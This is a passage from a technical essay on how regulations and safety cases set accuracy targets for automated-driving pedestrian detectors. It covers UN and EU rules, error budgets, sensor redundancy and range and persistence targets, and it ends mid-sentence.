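Outside the US, many countries use UN Regulation No. 152. It applies only to cars that have emergency braking, but governments can make the system compulsory, and the EU has required pedestrian braking on all new cars since July 2026. The UN test is milder than the American one. The pedestrian target crosses the road at 5 km/h in light of at least 2,000 lux. A passenger car has to avoid it at speeds up to 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h the car may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. The first series of amendments lowered the permitted impact speeds for pedestrians to those already set for collisions with cars, according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a database of regulatory documents.

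The UN rule also allows some failures. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if one run fails, as long as no more than 10% of all pedestrian runs fail. The manufacturer and the testing body must analyse the cause of every failure. This analysis is more informative than a pass because it may show that the detector lost the target, rather than that the brakes were slow. The provisions on repeated runs and failure analysis came into force in January 2021, according to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

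The regulation addresses false alarms in an appendix of scenarios in which the manufacturer must show that the car does not brake unnecessarily. According to the introduction, false braking should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off. This comes close to an acceptance criterion, but it sets no numerical limit and is based on drivers' patience rather than the risk of being hit from behind.

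The biggest gap in the regulations is testing in the dark. Germany proposed adding night-time pedestrian tests in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). A year later, a UN working group had draft requirements for pedestrians at night on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026).

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. It has no legal force and awards points instead of a pass or fail. A car that slows from 40 to 10 km/h before it touches the mannequin fails the American test but can earn part of the points from Euro NCAP, which therefore rewards improvements that would earn nothing under a pass/fail rule. However, the score is an even less direct measure of the detector. Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol*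 (2019) gave a car no points for pedestrian braking unless it had first scored at least 22 points in tests of how badly its front injures heads and legs, so a car with an excellent detector and a hard bonnet could score zero for braking. Since January 2026 the programme has scored crash avoidance separately from crash protection.

### What a clean record on the track can show

Suppose a car passes all *n* independent runs. If it fails each run with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the result rules out every *p* for which that chance is below 5%, which is every *p* above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 5.8% for 50 runs but 45% for five, so a car that passes all five runs might still hit the mannequin more than 40% of the time.

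Here are the chances that cars with different failure rates get through without a failure:

| True failure rate per run | Passes all 5 runs | Passes all 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 99.995% |

Fifty runs are enough to catch most bad systems, but not to distinguish a car that fails once in a thousand encounters from one that fails once in a million. That difference matters for a fleet that meets pedestrians all day. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the mannequin, track and lighting used in the test.

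Test results can change a lot when the conditions do. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* analyses track tests that NHTSA supervised in 2020, using eleven cars of that model year travelling at 40 km/h. The mannequin crossed the road, stood in it or walked away from the car, and the testers recorded whether the car gave a collision warning. Only two cars gave a warning in every run, one over 54 runs and the other over 55. Even if all those runs had been identical, each car's runs would rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

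Two other cars together warned in 36 of 37 daytime runs but in none of 22 night runs with low beams. In daylight, a fifth car warned every time the mannequin stood still or walked away, but never when it crossed. These cars are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current cars, but a regulation that tests only in daylight would still pass a car that gives no warning at night.

With so few runs, testers can also miss large differences. One car in Hsu's data warned in three of six night runs with a crossing mannequin and in five of six with one that did not cross. A statistical test could not distinguish this difference from chance. Testers also cannot be certain that the detector caused a missing warning, because it may have found the mannequin and later software may have suppressed the warning as unnecessary.

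### Whether to test the outcome or the detector

The main argument for testing the whole car is that regulators want to prevent contact with pedestrians. FMVSS 127 leaves the choice of sensors, the moment of braking and the brake force to the manufacturer, so a company can make up for a weak camera with a good radar. The regulator also does not have to rewrite the rule for each new type of detector.

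Outcome tests are also hard to game by choosing a favourable measure. A supplier can report recall without the confidence threshold, or mAP at a lenient IoU limit, but a track test records whether the car hit the mannequin. The Uber car in Tempe could have scored well on recall under a lenient matching rule, but it would have hit the target on a track.

However, it would have done so only if someone had thought of the scenario. Manufacturers can't choose a metric that flatters their systems, but they know the scenarios and the mannequin's exact specification in advance and can tune their systems to both. Letting testers pick any speed in a range makes this harder, but the mannequin still looks the same every time.

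Outcome tests also come too late to guide the detector's development. The team needs to know whether 97% recall at 40 m is enough long before there is a finished car to drive at a mannequin, and a failed run does not identify which component to improve. The tests work best as a minimum that every car has to reach, and the manufacturer still has to derive a performance target for the detector.

### Rules for automated driving

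A few mannequin scenarios cannot cover everything that a car without an attentive driver will meet. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks elsewhere, therefore begins with a general requirement that the system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

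Some of its requirements are more specific. The system has to avoid hitting a pedestrian in clear view who crosses at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. It also has to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, if the time to collision exceeds *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where *v* is the difference in speed. For a difference of 20 km/h, this is 0.81 seconds. The first term is the time to collision the car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 seconds is for reacting. The cut-in requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

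The original version for 60 km/h also requires the manufacturer to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m, and testers check the distance at which the sensing system detects a road user. Of these rules, this requirement comes closest to specifying a detector, but it sets a distance rather than a miss rate. A system that detects the test target at 50 m complies even if it would miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

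The UN is also preparing a global regulation for automated driving systems in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum welcomed progress on the draft in March 2026. The UN's 2024 guidelines for such rules combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, terms the regulation shares with ISO 21448. Unusually, the regulation also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other criteria if they can justify them. For a vehicle that averages 50 km/h, this is 2 deaths per billion km. At 25 km/h it is 4, so the figure allows slower services more deaths per kilometre. Unlike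 the braking rules, the regulation gives engineers a starting point from which they could derive a requirement for the detector.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall. Neither aim translates directly into a miss rate, because nobody has measured how often a careful and competent driver fails to see a pedestrian. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

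China relies on mandatory national standards. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft standard for systems that steer and brake under the driver's supervision. The draft also calls for assessing the complete vehicle, on test tracks and public roads. The US has no performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to assess automated driving, and expects to identify driving skills that testers can check objectively and repeatably.

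### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the one major law that directly addresses the accuracy of an AI model. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life, and providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes looks like an obvious high-risk system, since a safety component of a regulated product can qualify.

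Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and Article 2 exempts products on the list that includes vehicle approval from nearly all of the Act's duties. EU legislators did not want carmakers to go through two approval systems for one product. The Act amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A detector supplier will therefore have to meet an accuracy requirement only if the Commission includes one in those rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for AI in products to August 2028 at the latest, but this does not change what carmakers have to prove about a detector today, because those duties do not bind them directly.

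Even if the Commission copied Article 15 into vehicle law word for word, the law would not specify how accurate a detector must be, because the article sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. A supplier could declare an mAP of 60% or a recall of 99% for the same model, and the carmaker would still have to work out whether the model is accurate enough to keep the car from hitting people.

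## From an acceptable crash rate to an error budget for the detector

To decide how accurate a detector must be, a carmaker can start with the crash rate it accepts for the whole vehicle and divide it among the possible causes. The share for the detector's errors is its error budget. Published safety arguments often skip the division. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier template for safety cases with two sample claims: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in the template connects the two figures, so a reader cannot tell whether meeting the crash limit requires 87% accuracy, or a higher or lower figure.

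### A budget with invented figures

Suppose the developer of a driverless car accepts at most 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour in which the car hits a crossing pedestrian because its detector missed them. This is a tenth of the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, if every such crash counts as fatal. The other nine tenths have to cover every other way the car could kill someone.

The developer then needs two more figures. The first is how often a pedestrian crosses in front of the car so that it has to brake, say 0.1 times per hour. The second is how often a sustained miss, one so long that the car brakes too late, ends in a crash. Say this is 0.5, because half of the pedestrians stop or get clear in time. If *m* is the probability of a sustained miss in one encounter, the budget is

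0.1 × *m* × 0.5 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so *m* ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The detector may therefore fail in at most one of every 5 million encounters. This limit applies to whole encounters, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a few frames may still meet it.

The error budget depends on the acceptable failure rate it starts from. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) bases its example of an emergency braking system on 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, which it describes as the aerospace baseline, and divides this among failure modes, weighting each by how often the car meets the relevant conditions. With that rate, the invented car could miss only one pedestrian in 50 million. But aviation's limits vary with the severity of the consequences, and the limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour, a million times looser. A developer who borrows a limit from aviation still has to explain why a missed pedestrian is a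 failure of that severity.

### Dividing by hazard, scenario and condition

Salay and colleagues generalize this kind of arithmetic in the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for the part of a safety case that links the vehicle's crash rate to the test results of one perception component. Every claim is an upper limit on a probability, and formulas connect the limits, so engineers need test data or other evidence only for the lowest-level claims.

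The method first has to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. A misperception is any frame in which the detector's output differs from the ground truth. A misperception pattern is a set of drives defined by the errors they contain, such as all drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames. Whether such a pattern is dangerous depends on what the car is doing. Missing an oncoming vehicle for two seconds is harmless if the car is parked, but it can cause a crash if the car is waiting to turn left. A hazardous misperception pattern therefore combines a driving scenario, in which some behaviour by the car would lead to a crash, with the sequences of errors that would make the car behave that way.

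The developer divides the budget in four steps:

1. *By hazard.* The limit on all crashes caused by misperceptions has to cover the sum of the limits for each hazardous pattern, plus a remainder for hazards that nobody has listed.
2. *Within each hazard.* The crash rate for one pattern is the product of three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the error pattern is in that scenario, and how likely a crash is when both occur. In the invented example these are 0.1 per hour, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5. The developer also has to show that no other error by the detector could cause a crash in the same scenario, because the product would leave it out.
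3. *By condition.* Rain, low sun or a crowded street can make errors more likely without changing how the car ought to drive. By the law of total probability, the chance of the error pattern in a scenario is the sum, over all conditions, of its chance in each condition multiplied by the share of encounters that happen in that condition.
4. *By frame.* Engineers test detectors on single frames, so the last formula converts the chance of the whole error pattern into an error rate per frame.

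The third step lets a developer divide the budget unevenly among conditions. If 1% of the invented car's encounters happen on rainy nights and the developer assigns half of the budget to them, the detector may fail in one of every 100,000 encounters on rainy nights, but in only about one in 10 million otherwise. For the total to be correct, the conditions must cover every encounter without overlapping. Weather records can supply the share of encounters for some conditions, but the developer has to check these figures against the scenario, since rain is more common than average when the road is slippery.

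The fourth step gives the developer measures that count only errors belonging to a hazardous pattern, whereas recall and mAP count every error alike. Detector teams often retrain their models, and after each retraining they only have to measure these error rates again. The rest of the argument stays the same unless the car or its ODD changes.

### A stopped car in Karlsruhe

Salay and colleagues demonstrate the method from the bottom up, calculating which crash rate an existing detector's errors would allow. The detector, PointPillars, finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar data. The test frames come from KITTI, a set of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They analyse one hazard, in which the car using the detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and interrupts its braking because the detector has missed the stopped car.

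Braking comfortably from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at ten frames a second. In the equations of motion and a simulation, an interruption of 0.48 seconds, about five frames, could be enough to cause a crash if the car accelerated as hard as it could during that time. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses (nine plus five). The analysis counts any 14 misses among the 55 frames as a crash, which is deliberately pessimistic because the tracker would bridge two separate runs of seven misses without harm.

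They split the frames into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 m:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at that limit | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
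| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous series of misses in 10,000 encounters. The paper assumes a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m, which gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, this limit allows 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 5,000 km, from a single hazard.

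No carmaker could release a car on that figure, although it is an upper limit from a demonstration and the real rate may be much lower. The calculation is more useful for showing where the limit comes from. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of it, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. This is because there were only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin of error. If the same 4.5% had come from 1,479 frames, the total would be about a ninth as large with the same detector.

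The margin should be even wider. A rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means three misses, and the formula behind the 11% uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% on the miss rate, which raises the total about sixteenfold, to one dangerous series in roughly 600 encounters.

The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in this way, those cars alone would make the rate ten times the published total.

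### What a second sensor is worth

A developer is unlikely to be able to show that a single detector fails in only one of 5 million encounters. A second sensor makes the budget look much easier to meet. Suppose the invented car has a camera detector and a lidar detector and brakes if either reports a pedestrian. A sustained miss now requires both to fail. If they fail independently, each may miss a pedestrian in about one of 2,200 encounters, a probability of √(2 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

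Some causes, however, defeat both sensors at once. A parked van can hide a child from the camera and the lidar, and heavy spray can degrade both. If the same annotators labelled the training data for both detectors, they may have left out the same kinds of people. Let *s* be the share of each channel's misses that the other channel has too, and *p* the probability of a sustained miss in one channel. The probability that both miss is then *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)². Keeping it below 2 × 10⁻⁷ gives these limits:

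| Share of misses in common | Permitted misses per channel | One encounter in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,900 |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 |
| 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| all | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |

If the two channels have 1% of their misses in common, each needs a miss rate about 22 times lower than the calculation assuming independence suggests. A developer who wrongly assumed independence and built two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 2,200 would exceed the budget by a factor of 23. Above about 1%, shared misses account for nearly the whole budget, so reducing the misses unique to one sensor hardly helps.

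If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian, it also reacts to the false alarms of both. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors. The car brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian, so one sensor's mistake can neither prevent braking nor trigger it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Adding one to each count and two to the number of encounters, a standard way of allowing for small samples, gives estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, a developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, roughly 100 times as many.

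The arithmetic is right, but the saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If something blinded at least two of the sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the system's failure rate would be about ten times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters is enough to judge each sensor, but it would have a 90% chance of containing no such event, so it is far too small to show whether the sensors fail together. Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW's traffic-jam system has a separate step for analysing dependent performance, and a developer who claims a large benefit from redundancy needs a similar step.

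### Working upwards from a confusion matrix

A developer with a detector may want to know how often the detector's errors would make the car break a driving rule. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates this from a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each kind of object. In its example, a simulated car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a spot where a pedestrian may be standing on the sidewalk. The car must stop one cell before that spot if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop if there is some other object or nothing at all.

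They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For every position and speed of the car, they use the matrix to find how likely each label is, then work out how the controller would respond to it. The controller brakes for a pedestrian, slows down for another object and speeds up if the sidewalk seems empty. This gives the probability of every possible next position and speed. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the chain satisfies the rules.

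The paper's sample detector labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 cases, as another object in 2 and as an empty sidewalk in 3. A car that starts at top speed has to slow down in each of nine steps, so the detector must report a pedestrian or an object every time, and in the tenth step it must report a pedestrian. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895, which the paper misstates as 0.895. The car would stop properly only 9% of the time, so the detector is nearly useless to a fast car.

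The method also shows that no single detector setting is best for every rule. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stops more reliably for pedestrians but also stops more often when there are none.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray refined their matrix two years later in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023). They use a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance, because errors near the car matter in different driving states from errors far away. They also replace object labels with the facts the planner needs, such as whether there is any pedestrian in the area, since a car that stops for a group only has to detect one of its members. They tested YOLOv3, an older general-purpose detector, on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset without training it on them. Within 10 m it found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%), but it found at least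 one in 27 of the 101 images with pedestrians that close (27%). The second count suits a car that stops and waits, but it would overstate the detector's performance for a car that steers around people, which has to know where each of them is.

With this detector, the simulated car obeyed the rules only about 20% of the time, even at its lowest top speed. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability of obeying them came close to 1 once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians. These figures are a poor guide to real cars because the model has no tracker, so the car reacts to each wrong frame as if it had seen nothing before. In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it treats every step as a new chance of detection, even for a person the detector cannot recognise at all. Badithela and colleagues also left out predicted boxes that matched no annotated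 object, so all 2,722 images with nothing nearby count as correct, and the analysis cannot show how often the car would stop when nobody was there.

### Aircraft that brake for signs

Aviation has a longer tradition of dividing a permitted failure rate among components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this approach to a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system set a budget for missed signs of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the budget for each taxi operation is half of that, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

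The software examines 12 images while there is still time to stop and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If every image has the same, independent probability of a miss, the binomial formula gives a maximum of 12.4% per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. At 10%, the software would fail to confirm 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the budgeted rate. The earlier assessment used a different approximation and a threshold of five detections, and it allowed up to 19% misses per image, so two careful derivations for the same system can differ by almost a factor of two.

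The aircraft system's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is a thousand times looser than the budget for the invented car, which has nobody watching the road. But if the aircraft system had to meet the car's budget with the same rule of six images out of twelve, the permitted miss rate per image would only fall from 12.4% to about 4.4%. The drop is this small because the calculation multiplies seven independent probabilities, which makes even a very strict budget look easy to meet.

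Consecutive images of the same sign are far from independent. If a detector missed 10% of images and these all showed the same tenth of the signs, because those were dirty or had an unusual design, the software would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times its budget. Pai acknowledges the dependence but argues that it does not invalidate the requirements, since the independence assumption serves only to set them and engineers must verify them with realistic image sequences. This argument holds for the limit on missed signs but not for the limit on missed images, because a detector can meet the image limit while far exceeding the sign limit. For the same reason, Pai is wrong to describe the requirements as the "tolerable worst-case". A supplier's contract should therefore include the limit per sign or, in a car, per pedestrian.

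### How often, what else, and in which car

The more often the car encounters pedestrians, the fewer mistakes its detector may make per encounter. If the invented car works as a taxi near a school and has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour instead of once every ten hours, its detector may make only a tenth as many mistakes per encounter. As Betschinske and colleagues describe, ISO 21448's example for unintended braking sets a strict limit by combining the highest plausible mileage with the lowest plausible number of collisions. The equivalent for a missed pedestrian is to use the highest plausible number of encounters in the busiest part of the ODD. The number of encounters can also depend on the detector, for instance if engineers program the car to avoid busy roads because the detector performs badly there.

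The ISO example models dangerous events with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that they happen independently and at a constant rate. This assumption is doubtful for a fleet. If low sun at one crossing makes the detector miss people, every car with the same software may miss them there on the same evening.

The list of hazards is harder to check than the exposure rates. For the remainder that covers unlisted hazards, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios published by NHTSA, which accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The missing 0.6% could then serve as a basis for the remainder, but it is a share of crashes, which the developer would still have to convert into a rate. The crashes also involved human drivers, who don't make some of the errors that software makes. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the record of a pedestrian's movement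 when it changed its classification of her. An error budget that counted only missed boxes would not have included that failure.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of doubt about a detector's performance, including disagreement about what counts as a pedestrian, labelling mistakes, situations missing from the training and test data, and sensors that are misaligned in use. Czarnecki and Salay see no alternative to extensive testing and data collection on the road for situations that nobody could have constructed from existing knowledge. Until a developer has done that, the size of the remainder is a guess, and the Karlsruhe case study gives no figure for it.

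The method also assumes that the rest of the car works as designed. It can be adjusted for known failure rates, such as the camera's, but the design itself can be dangerous. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was part of the design, and it raised the chance that a late detection would end in a crash.

Ordinary changes elsewhere in the software can matter just as much. In the Karlsruhe example, suppose engineers set the tracker to drop an object after five missed frames instead of nine, perhaps to get rid of false alarms sooner. Ten misses, instead of 14, would then be enough for a crash. For ordinary scenes, the limit on dangerous series of misses would rise from about 1 in 87,000 encounters to 1 in 300, although the detector was the same. A supplier therefore cannot reuse one car's error budget for another, and the carmaker has to recalculate it whenever the tracker, the planner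 or the brakes change.

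## From stopping distance and frame rate to range and persistence targets

An error budget limits how many encounters with pedestrians may end in a sustained miss, but engineers still have to define a sustained miss. The definition depends on how far away the car has to detect a pedestrian and how long the detector can keep missing them before the car can no longer stop. These range and persistence targets follow from the car's speed, its brakes and the camera's frame rate, so a developer can calculate them without crash statistics.

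The detection range has to cover the distance the car travels before it starts to brake, plus the distance it then needs to stop:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its deceleration, and *t* is the time between the detector's first chance to find the pedestrian and the start of braking. In that time, the detector has to find the pedestrian, the tracker has to confirm the detection, the planner has to react, and the brakes have to build pressure. At *f* frames a second, the detector gets at most *f* × *t* attempts.

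### Fifty metres from a British crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derive targets of this kind for a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing in Britain. The car drives in daylight at up to 60 km/h, and its camera takes 30 images a second. The requirement for the whole vehicle is that it stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this, the team, from the supplier Bosch and the University of York, derives three targets for the detector, which the developers of SMIRK later reused:

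| Target | Reason given |
| --- | --- |
| When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it | At top speed, the car has to decide by then if it is to stop comfortably |
| The detector misses no pedestrian in more than 1 of 5 frames | Limited computing power may keep it from finding everyone in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
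| The reported position is within 50 cm of the true one | The team judged this a sufficient safety margin |

The paper gets the 50 m by assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces a car's speed by roughly 20 km/h every second, and it concludes that a car needs about 50 m to stop from 60 km/h. The correct distance is about 25 m, because the car stops in 3 seconds and averages 30 km/h over that time. It would cover 50 m in 3 seconds if it didn't slow down at all, which may be how the mistake arose.

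The mistake makes the target safer than its derivation suggests. The car has 25 m to spare, which at 60 km/h is 1.5 seconds or 45 frames, and the paper never mentions this reserve. But the reserve depends on how hard the car brakes. A loss of 20 km/h per second is 5.6 m/s², close to the 6 m/s² that UN Regulation No. 157 uses for avoiding a vehicle that cuts in, and few passengers would call that comfortable. In the Karlsruhe case study by Salay and colleagues, comfortable braking from 40 km/h took 5.5 seconds, or about 2 m/s². The choice makes a large difference at 60 km/h:

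| Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Left over from 50 m | Spare frames at 30 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 m/s² | 25 m | 25 m | 45 |
| 4 m/s² | 35 m | 15 m | 27 |
| 2.8 m/s² | 50 m | none | none |
| 2 m/s² | 69 m | 19 m too short | none |

A range target therefore means little unless the requirement also states the speed and the deceleration behind it.

The paper's rule for pedestrians who are not yet on the crossing will cause some needless stops and can still miss people who are about to cross. The car treats everyone within 1 m of the crossing as about to cross, and assumes that nobody further away will step onto it before the car gets there. But the car takes 3 seconds to cover 50 m at 60 km/h, and in that time someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 4 m. If a person is 3 m from the crossing when the car makes its decision 50 m away, they would reach it 2.2 seconds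 later, when the car is 14 m away and needs 25 m to stop. The zone would have to be about 4 m wide, or the car would have to predict where each person is going.

The position target also affects how wide this zone must be. If a pedestrian stands 80 cm from the crossing and the detector places them 50 cm too far out, their estimated position is 1.3 m away, outside the zone, and the car ignores them even though the detector has met its target. A developer who accepts errors of 50 cm therefore has to widen the zone by 50 cm. The paper doesn't show why 50 cm is enough, but it does guard against careless labels. If an annotated box cut off a pedestrian's arm, a detector could appear to be within 50 cm when it was not, so each box has to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

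### One frame in five

The second target could mean that the detector may have at most one miss in any five successive frames, or, more leniently, that it may miss a pedestrian in 20% of frames, in any order, which allows nine misses in the 45 spare frames.

Suppose the tracker reports a new pedestrian once it gets three boxes in a row. On the strict reading, it has them by frame 6 at the latest, after 0.2 seconds. On the lenient reading, the nine misses could fall on every third frame, so that the tracker gets its three boxes only at frame 30, leaving half a second for the planner and the brakes. If all nine misses came at the start instead, the tracker would confirm the pedestrian at frame 12, so scattered misses are worse than a single long gap for a new pedestrian. For a pedestrian the tracker already follows, the long gap is worse, because the tracker can bridge only scattered misses.

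The two readings also allow very different miss rates. A detector that misses 20% of frames at random meets the lenient target on average, but 26% of all groups of five frames would contain two or more misses. To reduce that share to about one group in 1,000, the detector could miss only 1% of frames. A carmaker and a supplier who had agreed on "1 in 5" could therefore expect miss rates that differ by a factor of 20.

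Under either reading, the target applies to every pedestrian without exception. No known detector would achieve that, so a large enough test is bound to find a violation. A developer therefore needs to specify the share of encounters in which the detector may miss the target, and derive that share from the error budget. The target also has no limit on false alarms, because Gauerhof and colleagues set aside the question of needless stops. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of error for stop signs. It gives targets of detection in 95% of frames within 80 m and false detections in less than 1% of frames, but does not show the calculation.

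A persistence target is easier to defend if it comes from the tracker and the car's motion. In Karlsruhe, the tracker dropped the stopped car after nine missed frames, and another five could cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same two numbers in a safety case for a different detector. The nine is a software setting, but the five represents about half a second of driving at ten frames a second. At 30 frames a second with the same tracker setting, half a second would be 15 frames. The tracker would drop the car after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.9. A crash would require 24 misses instead of 14, but they would last only 0.8 seconds instead of 1.4. So a requirement that counts frames has to state the frame rate, and engineers have to recalculate it when they replace the camera.

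### Why the test data could not support the targets

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, then checked both the detector and the data against their requirements. The detector's log-average miss rate (LAMR) was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It was 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall and below 8% for clearly visible pedestrians between 100 and 400 pixels tall.

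These figures don't settle whether the detector meets the target, though they look bad for one that may miss one frame in five. LAMR treats every image separately, so it doesn't measure how often the detector missed the same person in successive frames. JAAD's labels follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but the team had no software to test the target with them and left this for later. The team also reported no position errors in metres.

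The LAMR figures may not include people at the required distance. The size of a person in the image depends on the lens. If a lens covers 50° from side to side and the image is 1,280 pixels wide, as in the paper's example car, an adult 1.7 m tall at 50 m is about 47 pixels tall, which is too small to be counted in either figure.

Most JAAD images show pedestrians very close to the car, but the detector has to start finding people before the car is within 50 m of them, because detection should already be confident at that distance. The dataset also has no British crossings, fog, people running, people with visible disabilities, or images from worn or damaged cameras. The paper concludes that JAAD is insufficient and that a public dataset is mainly useful for exploring and refining the requirements. That seems right, and the distance problem is the most basic one. More data of the same kind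 would narrow the margin of error on the miss rate for people nearby, but would not measure the miss rate for people 50 m away.

### A budget for losing the lane

The targets for the crossing do not include probabilities. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to supply them for a different task, finding lane markings, in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their example car keeps to the middle of a 3.7 m lane on an American highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The car is 1.8 m wide, which leaves 0.95 m on either side.

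The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception failures may account for up to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this. Perception fails if its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row. When the detector reports no marking, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier markings for up to 0.94 seconds. The study treats this as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m.

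From these limits, the study derives requirements for the detector. Some of the steps can be checked:

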